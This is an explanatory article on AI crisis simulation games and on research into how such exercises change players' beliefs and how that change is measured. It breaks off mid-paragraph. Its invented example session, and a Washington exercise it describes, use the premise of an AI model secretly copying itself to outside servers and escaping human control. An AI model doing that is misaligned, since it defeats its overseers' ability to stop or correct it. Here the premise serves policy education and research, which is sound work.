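# Effects of AI crisis simulations on participants and on policy thinking

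## What is an AI crisis simulation, and who takes part?

An AI crisis simulation is an exercise in which people play roles in a fictional emergency or race involving advanced AI. Officials, company executives, researchers and students have taken part. Over a few hours, the players decide what a government or firm would do as events unfold, and afterwards they discuss what happened. The method comes from the military. In *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues follow the wargaming writer Peter Perla in dating strategic wargames to the early nineteenth century, when Baron von Reisswitz and his son developed a tabletop exercise to teach strategy to the Prussian General Staff. Business, medicine and education later adopted the method.

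In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) wrote that researchers who study AI futures had not yet used role-play. Their game, Intelligence Rising, developed from an exercise that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. Its players run states and technology companies that compete to build AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly. The three researchers thought a game suited the subject because several parties are in conflict, much depends on how they react to one another, and nobody has a full list of the options. They argued that an expert working alone cannot think through all those interactions.

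### One session, from briefing to debrief

In a typical session, invented here as an example, nine people meet for an afternoon and split into three teams representing the US government, the Chinese government and an American AI company. The scenario is set in 2029, and the company has found signs that its newest model is copying itself to outside servers. This would be a loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

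The facilitator, who runs the session, spends twenty minutes briefing the players. Each player gets a sheet listing their role, goals, powers and private information. The company's chief executive knows that the server logs are ambiguous. The American national security adviser has heard only a rumour. The Chinese team has an intelligence report that may be wrong.

Then the teams negotiate. The company could tell Washington, shut the model down and lose a product launch, or keep quiet. It publicly postpones the launch and secretly hires an outside firm to trace the copies. The Chinese team publicly offers talks while secretly trying to steal the model. The facilitator collects these decisions and works out the results, sometimes by rolling a die. The theft needs a five or a six to succeed, and it fails. The facilitator then announces that two weeks have passed, the story has leaked, and several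 hospitals have lost their scheduling systems, though nobody can tell whether the model or ordinary hackers did it. The second round starts from this situation, and the American team would be facing a different problem if the company had told Washington at once.

After three or four rounds, the facilitator stops play and opens the debrief. The players leave their roles, reveal what they kept secret during play, and discuss what the game did and did not show. One player might say that a real president would never have waited so long, and another that the ruling on the hospitals was unfair.

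Real sessions vary this pattern. In the early, unstructured games that Avin and colleagues describe, play ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, and alternated between negotiation, private actions, public actions and a "world update" from the facilitator. Players had to pursue their role's goals within real-world limits, but not too cautiously. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10% likely. In the debrief, players assessed how well their role had done, named the developments that surprised them and recorded any disagreement with the facilitator's rulings. The researchers considered this last step crucial, partly because it exposes gaps in the facilitator's knowledge.

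The later form of Intelligence Rising is more like a race than an emergency. A session usually has four to twelve players and takes about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Each round represents two years, so the story often covers ten to fourteen years. In the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, players learn that they will play as the United States, China, Tencent or Alphabet, and that the experience should help them pre-empt problems in AI development.

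### Three overlapping kinds of exercise

Organisers use several names for these events, and use them loosely.

A tabletop exercise is a simulation, usually a few hours long, in which participants discuss how they would respond to a scenario. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), these exercises are meant to generate discussion of the issues that a hypothetical emergency raises. In the simplest version, the organisers write every development in advance, so the participants' answers don't change the story.

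In a wargame, the players' answers do change the story. UK Strategic Command's *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024) defines wargames as models of warfare in which events "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by players". Opposing sides may compete, but the conflict need not be military. Under the definition in NATO's wargaming handbook, players make decisions, the game's mechanics introduce friction, and the players get feedback on the results. In the invented session above, the die supplied the friction, and the news about the leak and the hospitals was the feedback.

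A role-play simulation is a game in which each player acts for a person, country or organisation and negotiates with the others. Many AI exercises fit two or all three of these descriptions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), but players also take on roles, negotiate, and face the consequences of their decisions in the next round. Each turn, every team picks two open-ended policy actions and divides its research effort along a fixed "technology tree", which shows the AI advances that must come before others. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' moves at once. A full-scale wargame, by contrast, can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

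So people invited to a "tabletop exercise" don't learn much from that term about what they will be doing. They can learn more by asking whether the players' choices change the scenario and, if so, who decides how it changes.

### Games that teach and games that answer a question

The purpose of an exercise matters more than its format. Organisers run teaching games to give players some knowledge, skill or attitude. They run research games to learn from what the players do, and any change in the players is a by-product.

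Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise four types of games that inform policy, set out in 2020 by Elizabeth Bartels, a gaming specialist at the US research organisation RAND. A system exploration game draws out how experts think a policy problem works and may develop. An alternative conditions game varies the circumstances, such as whether a rival's AI programme is secret or public, to see how decisions differ. In an innovation game, players look for options that break with current policy. An evaluation game is used to judge players' actions against a standard of what they should have done.

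All four require the organisers to collect data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, though they think its open rules also make it useful for exploring possible futures. They say it is meant to explore how AI might plausibly develop and to "raise awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks" that advanced AI could bring.

These two aims, exploration and awareness-raising, can conflict. Exploration works best when players are free to act in ways the organisers did not expect, but organisers who want to raise awareness have a lesson in mind from the start. A facilitator who steers play towards that lesson may teach it well, but the session then gives weaker evidence of what real leaders would do in the same position.

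In an article on games in military education, Bartels describes a further problem with teaching through role-play. Players in a complex role-play draw heavily on their own experience, and the instructor cannot check everything they tell one another. She sees a "very real chance" that play will firmly reinforce incorrect information. She thinks such games may suit inexperienced groups less well, and that they generally need activities afterwards to correct mistakes and assess what people learned. On that account, a session that runs late and skips the debrief leaves out a necessary part of the teaching.

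### Who plays and who organises

The fullest count of players comes from Intelligence Rising. Three facilitators, who also helped design the game, ran 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues break the sessions down by type of group.

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| University course | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
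| Student group | 6 |
| Conference | 5 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

University courses, training courses, student groups and academic groups account for 22 of the 43 games, and AI companies for fewer than one in ten. All five conference games took place at meetings of the Effective Altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI or work on its risks. These games were also the largest, with 20 to 60 players, while the other groups usually had 8 to 12.

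The table has no row for government bodies. Brammer and colleagues write that more than 250 people "from governments, tech firms, think tanks and beyond" have played the game, so some officials have taken part, probably with a think tank, a course or one of the three "other" groups.

At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or AI governance, or were training to. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players already did such work, and in another 15, more than half were training for it. Another 14 included at least a couple of people from either group. Groups heard of the game by word of mouth, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this kept the players socially clustered around people interested in AI strategy and AI risk. About half of the games took place in the United Kingdom. Their paper records what the facilitators took from the games,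 including how the facilitators' own views changed, but has no survey data from players.

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise in Washington for a different audience, on the sidelines of a Johns Hopkins University symposium that brought together people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's account of the day, describes a scenario that begins with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference follow, then weaknesses in infrastructure, then the possibility that China has built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). Participants played the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the Chinese government, among others, and had to decide what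 to believe and how to respond with incomplete information.

Governments also organise exercises. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has run some on AI security incidents, with companies taking part. Bartels notes that RAND's Australian branch has run games on how a whole government would respond to a cyber incident, though these were not about AI. They used real experts from different fields instead of assigning roles.

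AI companies have gone from playing these games to designing them. Google DeepMind worked on a game about AI's effects on science with Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that has overseen Intelligence Rising since 2022. The SXSW London programme entry for *Decision-Making at the Edge* lists both as presenting the game to a festival audience, alongside the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research. That audience has little in common, beyond the format, with people who play a Central Intelligence Agency director in Washington, and there is no reason to expect the games to affect both groups in the same way.

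### What organisers hope to change

Organisers are fairly open about wanting to affect the people who play. Emergency management exercises can also have this aim. *Tabletop Exercise*, a glossary entry from the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), through which US states help each other in disasters, lists "achieving a change in attitude" among the typical objectives. The stated aims of AI exercises cover at least six different outcomes.

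The most straightforward aim of a simulation is to teach participants about AI. CSER wants players of Intelligence Rising to learn key lessons from research on AI governance. A player might learn, for example, how few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

Concern (how much a danger worries someone) and perceived likelihood (how probable they think it is) are harder to distinguish in what organisers write. CSER also hopes to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and companies and to students of AI governance. This could mean that players should think the risks more probable, or only that they should find them easier to picture. The phrase "raising awareness" is ambiguous in the same way.

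Preparedness is the ability to respond if the event comes. It is the traditional reason for emergency exercises, which planners use to check whether their plans work. Avin and colleagues list training for future challenges as one of their game's two main purposes. Finding a gap in the plans is only a first step towards preparedness, because the gap remains until someone fills it. Peter Huang, who learned of such a gap at the Washington exercise, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such contingencies.

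Policy preferences are less often a formal aim, although Avin and colleagues hope role-play can promote "shared visions for beneficial AI". The sixth outcome is contact between participants. RAND lists bringing different communities together as a use of serious games, and Bartels thinks role-play among experienced people can quickly build trusting relationships.

The six can change separately, and sometimes in opposite directions, so they are not degrees of a single thing. Suppose an official gave a serious loss-of-control incident a 5% chance within ten years, then spent an afternoon failing to contain one in a simulation. She may still say 5%, since the scenario was fictional and gave her no evidence about how often such incidents happen. But she may be far more worried, because she can now imagine having to deal with one. A colleague from an emergency planning office may leave with his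 worry and his estimate unchanged but be better prepared, because he has learned that his agency has no power to order a data centre to shut down, and he now has the phone number of someone who does. A third player, whose team handled the crisis well, might go home less worried than she came.

A simulation can change players' beliefs in the same way but lead them to prefer different policies. Two players may both come to think that a dangerous race is likely, but one concludes that governments need a treaty and the other that his country had better win. Surveying them only about the likelihood of a race would show the same effect on both, while their answers about treaties would move apart.

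The outcomes also differ in whether an increase is an improvement. Better preparation is welcome on almost any view of the risk, provided it doesn't take too many resources. Greater concern or a higher probability estimate is an improvement only if the participant's original level was too low. Groups that recruit by word of mouth among people worried about AI could include players who overestimate the danger, and a good exercise would lower their estimates.

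## How could a game change what a player believes?

Two players can leave the same session equally worried for different reasons. One might have learned that her government cannot inspect an AI company's servers, while the other might have spent three hours arguing that China must be stopped and begun to believe it. These ways of becoming worried lead to different predictions about who will change their mind, in which direction, and whether reading a pamphlet would have the same effect. Psychologists studied most of them long before the first AI crisis simulation, but mainly in short experiments, often on students, so applying their results to a four-hour game takes some guesswork.

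### Learning facts

If a game works by giving players information, their scores on factual questions should rise, people who already knew the facts should hardly change their beliefs, and a good briefing paper should work about as well as the game. Some players clearly do learn things. Peter Huang learned from the Washington exercise that no plan existed for the kind of crisis he had just played. Players of a climate tipping-point game raised their estimate for the collapse of coral reefs, after the organisers had said in their opening talk that this threshold had probably already been crossed.

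AI exercises often open with a briefing, which might have had the same effect on people who heard it and then went home. A survey at the end of the day cannot show whether the briefing or the game changed players' minds. Players can also learn things that are false. For example, a facilitator might keep the story moving by ruling that thieves get a stolen model running within two weeks. The facilitator made up that figure, but a player with no technical background may remember it as a fact about AI.

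### Living with a decision

Many people who run games think that players learn most from the consequences of their own choices. *The Effectiveness of Experiential Methods in Training and Education*, a review of research on role-playing, repeats a list of advantages that supporters claim for the method, including that it puts the player psychologically "inside" the problem, involves the emotions and gives continuous feedback. If games work this way, people who make the decisions should change more than people who watch, and the change should depend on how their own session went.

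A small experiment from 1965 comes close to testing the first prediction. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann recruited 26 young women who smoked. Fourteen acted out a visit to a doctor, played by the experimenter, who told them they had lung cancer. The other twelve listened to a recording of such a session. The women who had played the patient afterwards cut down their smoking more than the listeners did, so acting out the scene seems to have had an effect beyond the information it contained. But these women were acting out a possible result of something they did every day, whereas someone who plays the head of an AI company will probably never run one and has no equivalent habit to give up.

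The second prediction implies that luck could affect what players believe. In many games a die roll partly determines the outcome, so one team may contain the escaped model while another that made the same decision does not. If players learn from consequences, the first team may go home reassured and the second alarmed, although neither has better evidence about the real world.

### Watching other people

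Players also see how others behave when time is short and trust is low. A player who assumed that rival governments would share information during an AI emergency may watch sensible people refuse. This should mainly affect beliefs about people and institutions, such as whether a pause in AI development would hold. It gives players no obvious reason to change their views on whether AI systems will try to escape human control.

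The experimental support here is weak, partly because the effect is hard to isolate. A researcher would need to plant some actors who cooperate and others who cheat, assign players to them at random, and keep everything else the same. Players could also learn the wrong lesson. In the early games that Avin and colleagues describe, players had to try an occasional long shot, and a newcomer who forgot that rule could mistake a deliberately unusual betrayal for normal behavior by leaders. It is safer to draw conclusions about leaders when the other players have done the jobs they are portraying, but even those players know that nobody will be hurt.

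### Arguing a role

People who defend a position aloud can end up persuading themselves. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King brought students together in threes. Each student gave an informal talk on one topic from a prepared outline, as though he sincerely held the view in it, and listened to the other two students talk on different topics. The topics were how many cinemas would survive television, how much meat would be available and how soon science would cure the common cold. On two of the three, the speakers moved further towards the forecast in the outline than the listeners did.

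Janis and King suspected that improvising an argument changed the speaker's opinion. In a second experiment, in 1956, some students read a script silently, some read it aloud, and some read it and then made the case in their own words. The improvisers changed their opinions most, although they were less satisfied with their performance than the students who had read aloud.

Psychologists have offered several explanations. People who have to argue a case look for points in its favour and neglect the others. They may trust an argument more because they thought of it themselves, and they can choose the arguments they find convincing. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, noted that three of the theories behind these explanations make competing predictions about how an issue's importance affects whether role-playing changes attitudes more than passive exposure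 does. This leaves some doubt about how strong the effect is in AI games, whose players often care far more about the subject than the students in 1954 cared about cinemas.

Self-persuasion makes the unusual prediction that players should move towards the position of the role they were given. After a session about a race between the United States and China, the American team might favour export controls more strongly and the Chinese team might find them less reasonable. These shifts could cancel out, leaving the average for the whole room unchanged. But if all the players argue from the same premise, such as very powerful AI arriving by 2030, self-persuasion would push them all towards believing it. The 1954 experiment is relevant because its students changed their forecasts, and an arrival date for powerful AI is also a forecast.

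### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained how an event might happen, and thought this was because explaining it created causal connections. Players in a crisis simulation both imagine the emergency and have to explain how each development led to the next.

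In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter similarly found that people asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, a review of work in psychology and neuroscience, also describes experiments in which imagining a new event made people think it more likely that they had experienced it in the past.

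The effect seems to depend on how easily players can picture the event. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read murder cases where the defendant said that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. AI disasters are hard to picture without help. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) makes the general point that unprecedented futures take more imagination than familiar sequences of events. A facilitator does most of this imagining for the players by supplying details such as a leaked memo, a failing hospital and a phone call from Beijing.

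Repetition and emotion may add to this. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had people repeatedly simulate encounters with others that might occur in their own futures. Repetition made positive and negative encounters seem more plausible, but not neutral ones. Players in a crisis game return to the same tense scenario for several rounds, so the game ought to have a similar effect. But losing control of AI is a less familiar event than a quarrel with a friend, so the size of any effect on players is unknown.

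To test whether imagining a scenario makes it seem more likely, organisers could ask players to estimate the likelihood of two equally alarming AI scenarios, run a game of only one, and then ask again. If imagination is responsible, the players' estimates should rise mostly for the scenario they played. A general lesson about AI risk would raise both estimates.

### Making a risk feel closer

Organisers often hope that a game will make AI risk feel less remote. The usual theory behind this hope is construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. It holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the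 day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory recognises distance in time, space, social relation (whether something happens to people like you) and likelihood.

A game could make an abstract event like "loss of control in the 2030s" concrete by having players decide which hospital gets the last working backup system. If concreteness and closeness go together, players who make such decisions should feel that the event is nearer.

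Hundreds of published experiments support the theory, but many of its findings may not replicate. Calderon and colleagues organised new tests in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. In each test, participants thought about something near or distant and then chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of everyday actions. Locking a door, for example, could be described as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock".

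The researchers measured the difference between the groups in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The original experiment on distance in time had found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations, but the new one found only 0.08. Out of 19 actions, people thinking about the distant future chose the abstract description for an average of 9.4, compared with 9.1 for people thinking about the near future. The effect of distance in space fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance had an effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding more pleasant.

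Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that the project included many inattentive people and non-native speakers, that some translations lost the original meaning, and that some of its ways of creating distance were weak or confusing. They also report a new replication in which distance in time does have an effect. The complaint about inattention looks the weakest, because Calderon and colleagues got almost the same estimates after excluding people who failed a comprehension check. The other complaints are harder to dismiss. But a separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with 6,513 people in total, and 19 failed to replicate. There may still be a small effect of distance in time, but the theory's effects are probably not as large as first reported.

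This matters less for games, because the 78 laboratories tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. They did not test whether concrete experience makes a risk feel close. A game could make a risk feel close even if the theory is wrong about why.

It is less clear that feeling closer to a problem then changes what people do. In *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 40 surveys and other correlational studies and found that people who felt climate change was more distant did less about it. The correlation was -0.24, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. When they combined 34 experiments that had tried to reduce the distance, the effect on action was only 0.03. One explanation is that feeling close to climate change is partly a result of already caring about it. Another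 is that the experiments were too weak. Langlais and colleagues found larger effects when researchers tried to reduce several kinds of distance at once, as a game usually does.

Two other climate experiments suggest that any effect would be modest. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* compared 11 ways of changing minds among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened climate beliefs the most, but by only 2.3%. In *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences*, 700 Republicans considered disasters that varied separately in time, place, probability and who was hit. Disasters that hit people like themselves moved their attitudes by two to five percentage points, while nearness in time or space and higher probability generally made no reliable difference. On that evidence, a game designer would do better to choose victims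 whom the players identify with than to bring the date forward from 2035 to 2029.

### An experiment with personalised stories

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that a simulation can make a policy risk feel close. The researchers built an AI system that helps people write stories in which a future event affects their own lives. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system uses the answers to write an opening scene and to work out, without showing them, how the event would affect them. They then continue the story themselves, and when they pause, the system suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

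The team ran two preregistered experiments with American adults, recording its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The first was about science funding and had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because of cuts to medical training grants. A second group read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The third used the writing system for an unrelated topic, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment used the same design with 894 participants, but was about a cyberattack on satellites. Its reading group got a scenario from a NATO workshop about everyday life after such an attack.

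Afterwards, participants answered questions about how close the issue felt and which policies they supported. The table gives the advantage of the personalised story in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
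| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a personalised story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. An advantage of 0.80 means that person felt closer to it than about 79% of those who wrote about something else. On the original nine-point scale, which measured how clearly people could imagine funding cuts affecting them, the averages were 7.6 for personalised stories, 6.7 for the expert's story and 5.7 for unrelated writing.

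The effect on closeness was almost the same for both topics, but the effect on attitudes was weak for science funding and substantial for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people already had settled views about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. They did not vary how settled people's views were, so this remains a hypothesis. The personalised story also had practically no effect on the attitudes of people who were more familiar with science funding. Players of AI games who already work on AI governance may be hard to persuade for the same reason.

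In about a third of the substantive positive comments on the satellite exercise, participants said they had discovered how much of daily life depends on satellites, often mentioning card payments. The most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In both experiments, some people became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy question.

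Participants reported their feelings straight after the task, so the results don't show whether the effects lasted a week. The comparison in the first experiment was also uneven, because one group imagined losing something and the other read about a medical success. The researchers measured closeness and attitudes at the same moment, so they could not establish that one caused the other.

This exercise had little in common with a group game beyond the use of imagination. Each participant sat alone at a computer for six or seven minutes and wrote as themselves, with no opponent to bargain with, no facilitator to rule on moves and no debrief. They imagined an event happening to them, whereas players in a crisis simulation usually act as officials or executives and help to cause what follows. The experiments therefore support the idea that vivid, personal detail can make a risk feel near, but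 they cannot show what negotiation or responsibility would add. Participants who felt more in control of their story did not hold more supportive attitudes, which is a small reason not to assume that control persuades people.

### Closer is not the same as likelier

To measure closeness, the As-If Machine experiments asked participants whether the event felt concrete, whether they could imagine its effects and whether the issue seemed relevant to their lives. The reported results don't cover how probable participants thought the event was. A woman who realises, halfway through her story, that she could not buy food without a working card reader has good reason to think a satellite attack would hurt her more than she had supposed, but no new reason to think anybody will carry one out.

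A risk can move closer in time, place or social relation, or become easier to picture, while its probability stays the same. Construal-level theory makes this easy to miss because it counts likelihood as a fourth kind of distance, so a risk that comes to seem likelier has also moved closer. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* draws a similar distinction, using "plausibility" for how far people can imagine a future and treat it as something to act on, and "probability" for the formal estimate. Plausibility in this sense can be enough for planning. A hospital manager who can picture a week without computers will write a better contingency plan, whatever the odds of needing it.

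Sometimes a game gives players a reason to change their estimate of a risk. They may notice a route to disaster that they had overlooked, or learn that a safeguard they were relying on does not exist, although people disagree about whether events in an invented scenario can justify the change. At other times, the estimate rises only because the scene now comes easily to mind. In either case, players would probably tell the organisers that the risk "feels more real".

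## How is a change in belief measured?

Organisers often try to find out whether a game changed players' minds by asking a question at the end of the day, such as "Are you more concerned about AI than you were this morning?" To answer, players have to remember how concerned they were before the game. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) discuss the weaknesses of such "then" questions, in which people finish a programme and rate themselves as they were before it. They may remember poorly, and they may exaggerate their improvement to make a good impression. A question asked afterwards therefore can't really replace a survey taken before the game.

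### Asking the same people twice

In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions before and after the game. This shows whether players' answers changed, as long as the organisers match each person's two forms. Suppose six of ten players rate their concern at 6 out of 7 and the other four rate it at 3, for an average of 4.8. If those four leave before the second survey and the other six repeat their answers, the average rises to 6 even though the matched forms show no change.

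Matching each person's answers from before and after is awkward when people want to stay anonymous. An official may not want her department to know that she gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a study of suicide prevention in the US military, notes that military personnel are more likely to underreport suicidal thoughts when researchers can identify them. A common solution is a code that each person builds from private facts. For *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings*, researchers asked for the first three letters of the first road a person lived on, the day of the month they were born and the last two letters of their mother's maiden name. People could give the same code six months later without giving their names.

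Codes fail fairly often. *CANDIDATE*, a paper on a tool for generating them, cites a study of 745 people in which codes linked 75.2% of the records, left 22.1% unmatched and matched 2.7% to the wrong person. The suicide-prevention researchers cite match rates as high as 92.7%. Codes work better in small groups, according to *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program*, so they suit games with a dozen players.

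Taking the first survey could affect how players answer the second. They might repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real change, or work out what the organisers are testing and give the answers they think are wanted. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites work by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who found that asking the same people twice gave much the same results as comparing separate groups, but with more precision. However, *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of relatively practised survey-takers. Officials may respond differently to being asked the same questions twice.

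### Adding people who did not play

A rise in matched responses still doesn't show that the game caused the change. The textbook chapter *Limitations of the pre-post design* warns that surveying only the people who took part "almost always gives a misleadingly rosy impression". Players may have read an alarming news story between the two surveys, or the first survey may have prompted them to think more about the topic.

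To rule out such explanations, organisers need a control group of comparable people who answer both surveys without playing. If this group carries on with its normal work, organisers learn whether the whole event had an effect. Organisers who want to know whether playing adds anything to being told the same facts can instead give the control group a lecture containing them.

The groups also need to be alike at the start. People who choose a game over a lecture may already be more willing to change their minds, so organisers assign people to groups by drawing lots, which researchers call random assignment. The groups then differ at the start only by chance. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can interpret later differences as effects of the treatment plus some random noise.

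A delayed follow-up shows whether a change lasted. Flädjemark, Schubert and Porter (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of a digital education programme for Swedish municipal politicians*, surveyed local politicians responsible for elder care about an online course on the working conditions of care staff. The politicians rated their own knowledge higher within two weeks of the course, and about as high three months later. The study had no control group, and Flädjemark and colleagues acknowledge that the politicians could have learned from care staff or relatives in the meantime, or because the questionnaire prompted them to. They describe a design that would separate these causes using four groups: people who take the course and people who don't, each split by whether they answer the first survey. Few AI exercises have enough players to fill four groups.

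### Forty players and a lecture

In an invented example, 40 people rate their concern about advanced AI from 1 to 7 in a survey and then play a crisis simulation. Twelve skip the second survey, and the average rating among the other 28 rises by 0.6 points. In a comparable group, all 40 people answer both surveys, one before and one after a lecture on the same subject, and their average rating rises by 0.4 points.

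Concern rose by 0.6 points among the 28 players who answered twice. It also rose among the lecture audience, so the organisers' best estimate of what playing added beyond a lecture is 0.2 points. They don't know how much either event raised concern compared with attending neither, because they had no comparison group that did so. A news story that week could have raised concern in both groups.

Even the 0.2-point difference between the game and the lecture could disappear if the 12 missing players were counted. If their concern did not change, the average rise across all 40 players was 0.42, almost the same as for the lecture. If each of them became half a point less concerned, perhaps because they thought the scenario was silly, the average rise was 0.27, less than for the lecture. If each became a full point more concerned, it was 0.72.

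Chance could also explain some of these results. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the average rise among the 28 players is about 0.2 to 1.0, so the rise is probably real. The interval for the game's advantage over the lecture is about -0.3 to 0.7, so the game may have no advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.2, the organisers would need about 390 people in each group.

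None of this tells them whether players now think a disaster more probable, because the survey asked only about concern.

### Which way the errors push

Volunteers who already care about AI can bias the result in either direction. They may be more open to the game's message than officials whose managers sent them, so their increase in concern would overstate the game's effect on officials in general. They may also be so worried already that their concern has little room to rise, in which case the survey would understate the game's effect on people new to the subject.

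The second possibility is partly a ceiling effect, which hides increases. Someone who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale cannot go up. Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues (2026) probably ran into this in *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI*, in which 16 teenage girls played two games about bias in AI-generated images. After one game, the girls whose understanding improved averaged 14.0 years old, while those who showed no change averaged 15.9. The researchers believe the older girls had already given good answers before they played.

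Demand effects usually inflate a result, because people give the answer they think the organiser wants. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately varied the cues about what they expected. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. The effect varied widely, and in a new study it could plausibly range from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it.

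Other researchers are less worried. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told some participants in online surveys what the researchers hoped to find. Across more than 12,000 people, this made no detectable difference on average, even when the researchers offered money for the expected answer. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the impact is probably limited and that good design normally deals with it. But Mummolo and Peterson note that in laboratories, demand effects come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person. Players of a crisis simulation spend an afternoon with a facilitator, who may then hand them the survey. If their ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, a demand effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be as large as the game's whole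 advantage in the invented example.

Drop-out probably inflates most results, since players who enjoyed the day are more likely to fill in another form. Busy officials also drop out for reasons unrelated to the game, so organisers should check who dropped out. Of the 81 Swedish politicians who answered the first survey, 35 answered the second and 35 the third. Women made up 63% of the first group and 80% of those who answered after three months.

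A person's answers vary a little from day to day, so someone who gives an unusually high or low answer once will probably give one closer to the average next time. This is called regression to the mean. In *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Linden (2013) reports on 34 people with poor physical health scores in the control group of a health-coaching study. Their average score rose from about 37 to 45 on a 100-point scale in three months, although they had received no coaching.

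An organiser could make the same mistake by announcing that the least worried players changed most. Even without the game, some of them would have given higher answers the second time, and some of the most worried players would have given lower ones. These changes roughly cancel out across the whole group, unless people signed up when their worry was unusually high or low. *The need to control for regression to the mean* points out that patients tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, and then improve whether or not the treatment works. Similarly, someone who joins an AI exercise after reading a frightening headline may be calmer a month later, which would make the game look reassuring.

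Answers given before players go home overstate how much their beliefs have changed, because the afternoon was unusual and perhaps exciting, and the scenario is still fresh. A follow-up some months later largely removes this error, but it allows more time for other events to change their views.

### A trial of interactive lessons about AI

When people improve after using an interactive tutorial, the interactive format may not be the cause. This distinction matters in a trial by Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, which randomly assigned 605 American adults to one of three conditions. One group used an interactive web tutorial that let them change settings and watch an AI system respond. A second read the same explanations in a static PDF. The third took both tests with no tutorial in between. Each person had one of four topics: diversity, fairness, how datasets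 reflect their makers' assumptions, or large language models. The tests described realistic situations, such as a company using AI to sort job applications, and asked people to identify the problem and choose remedies.

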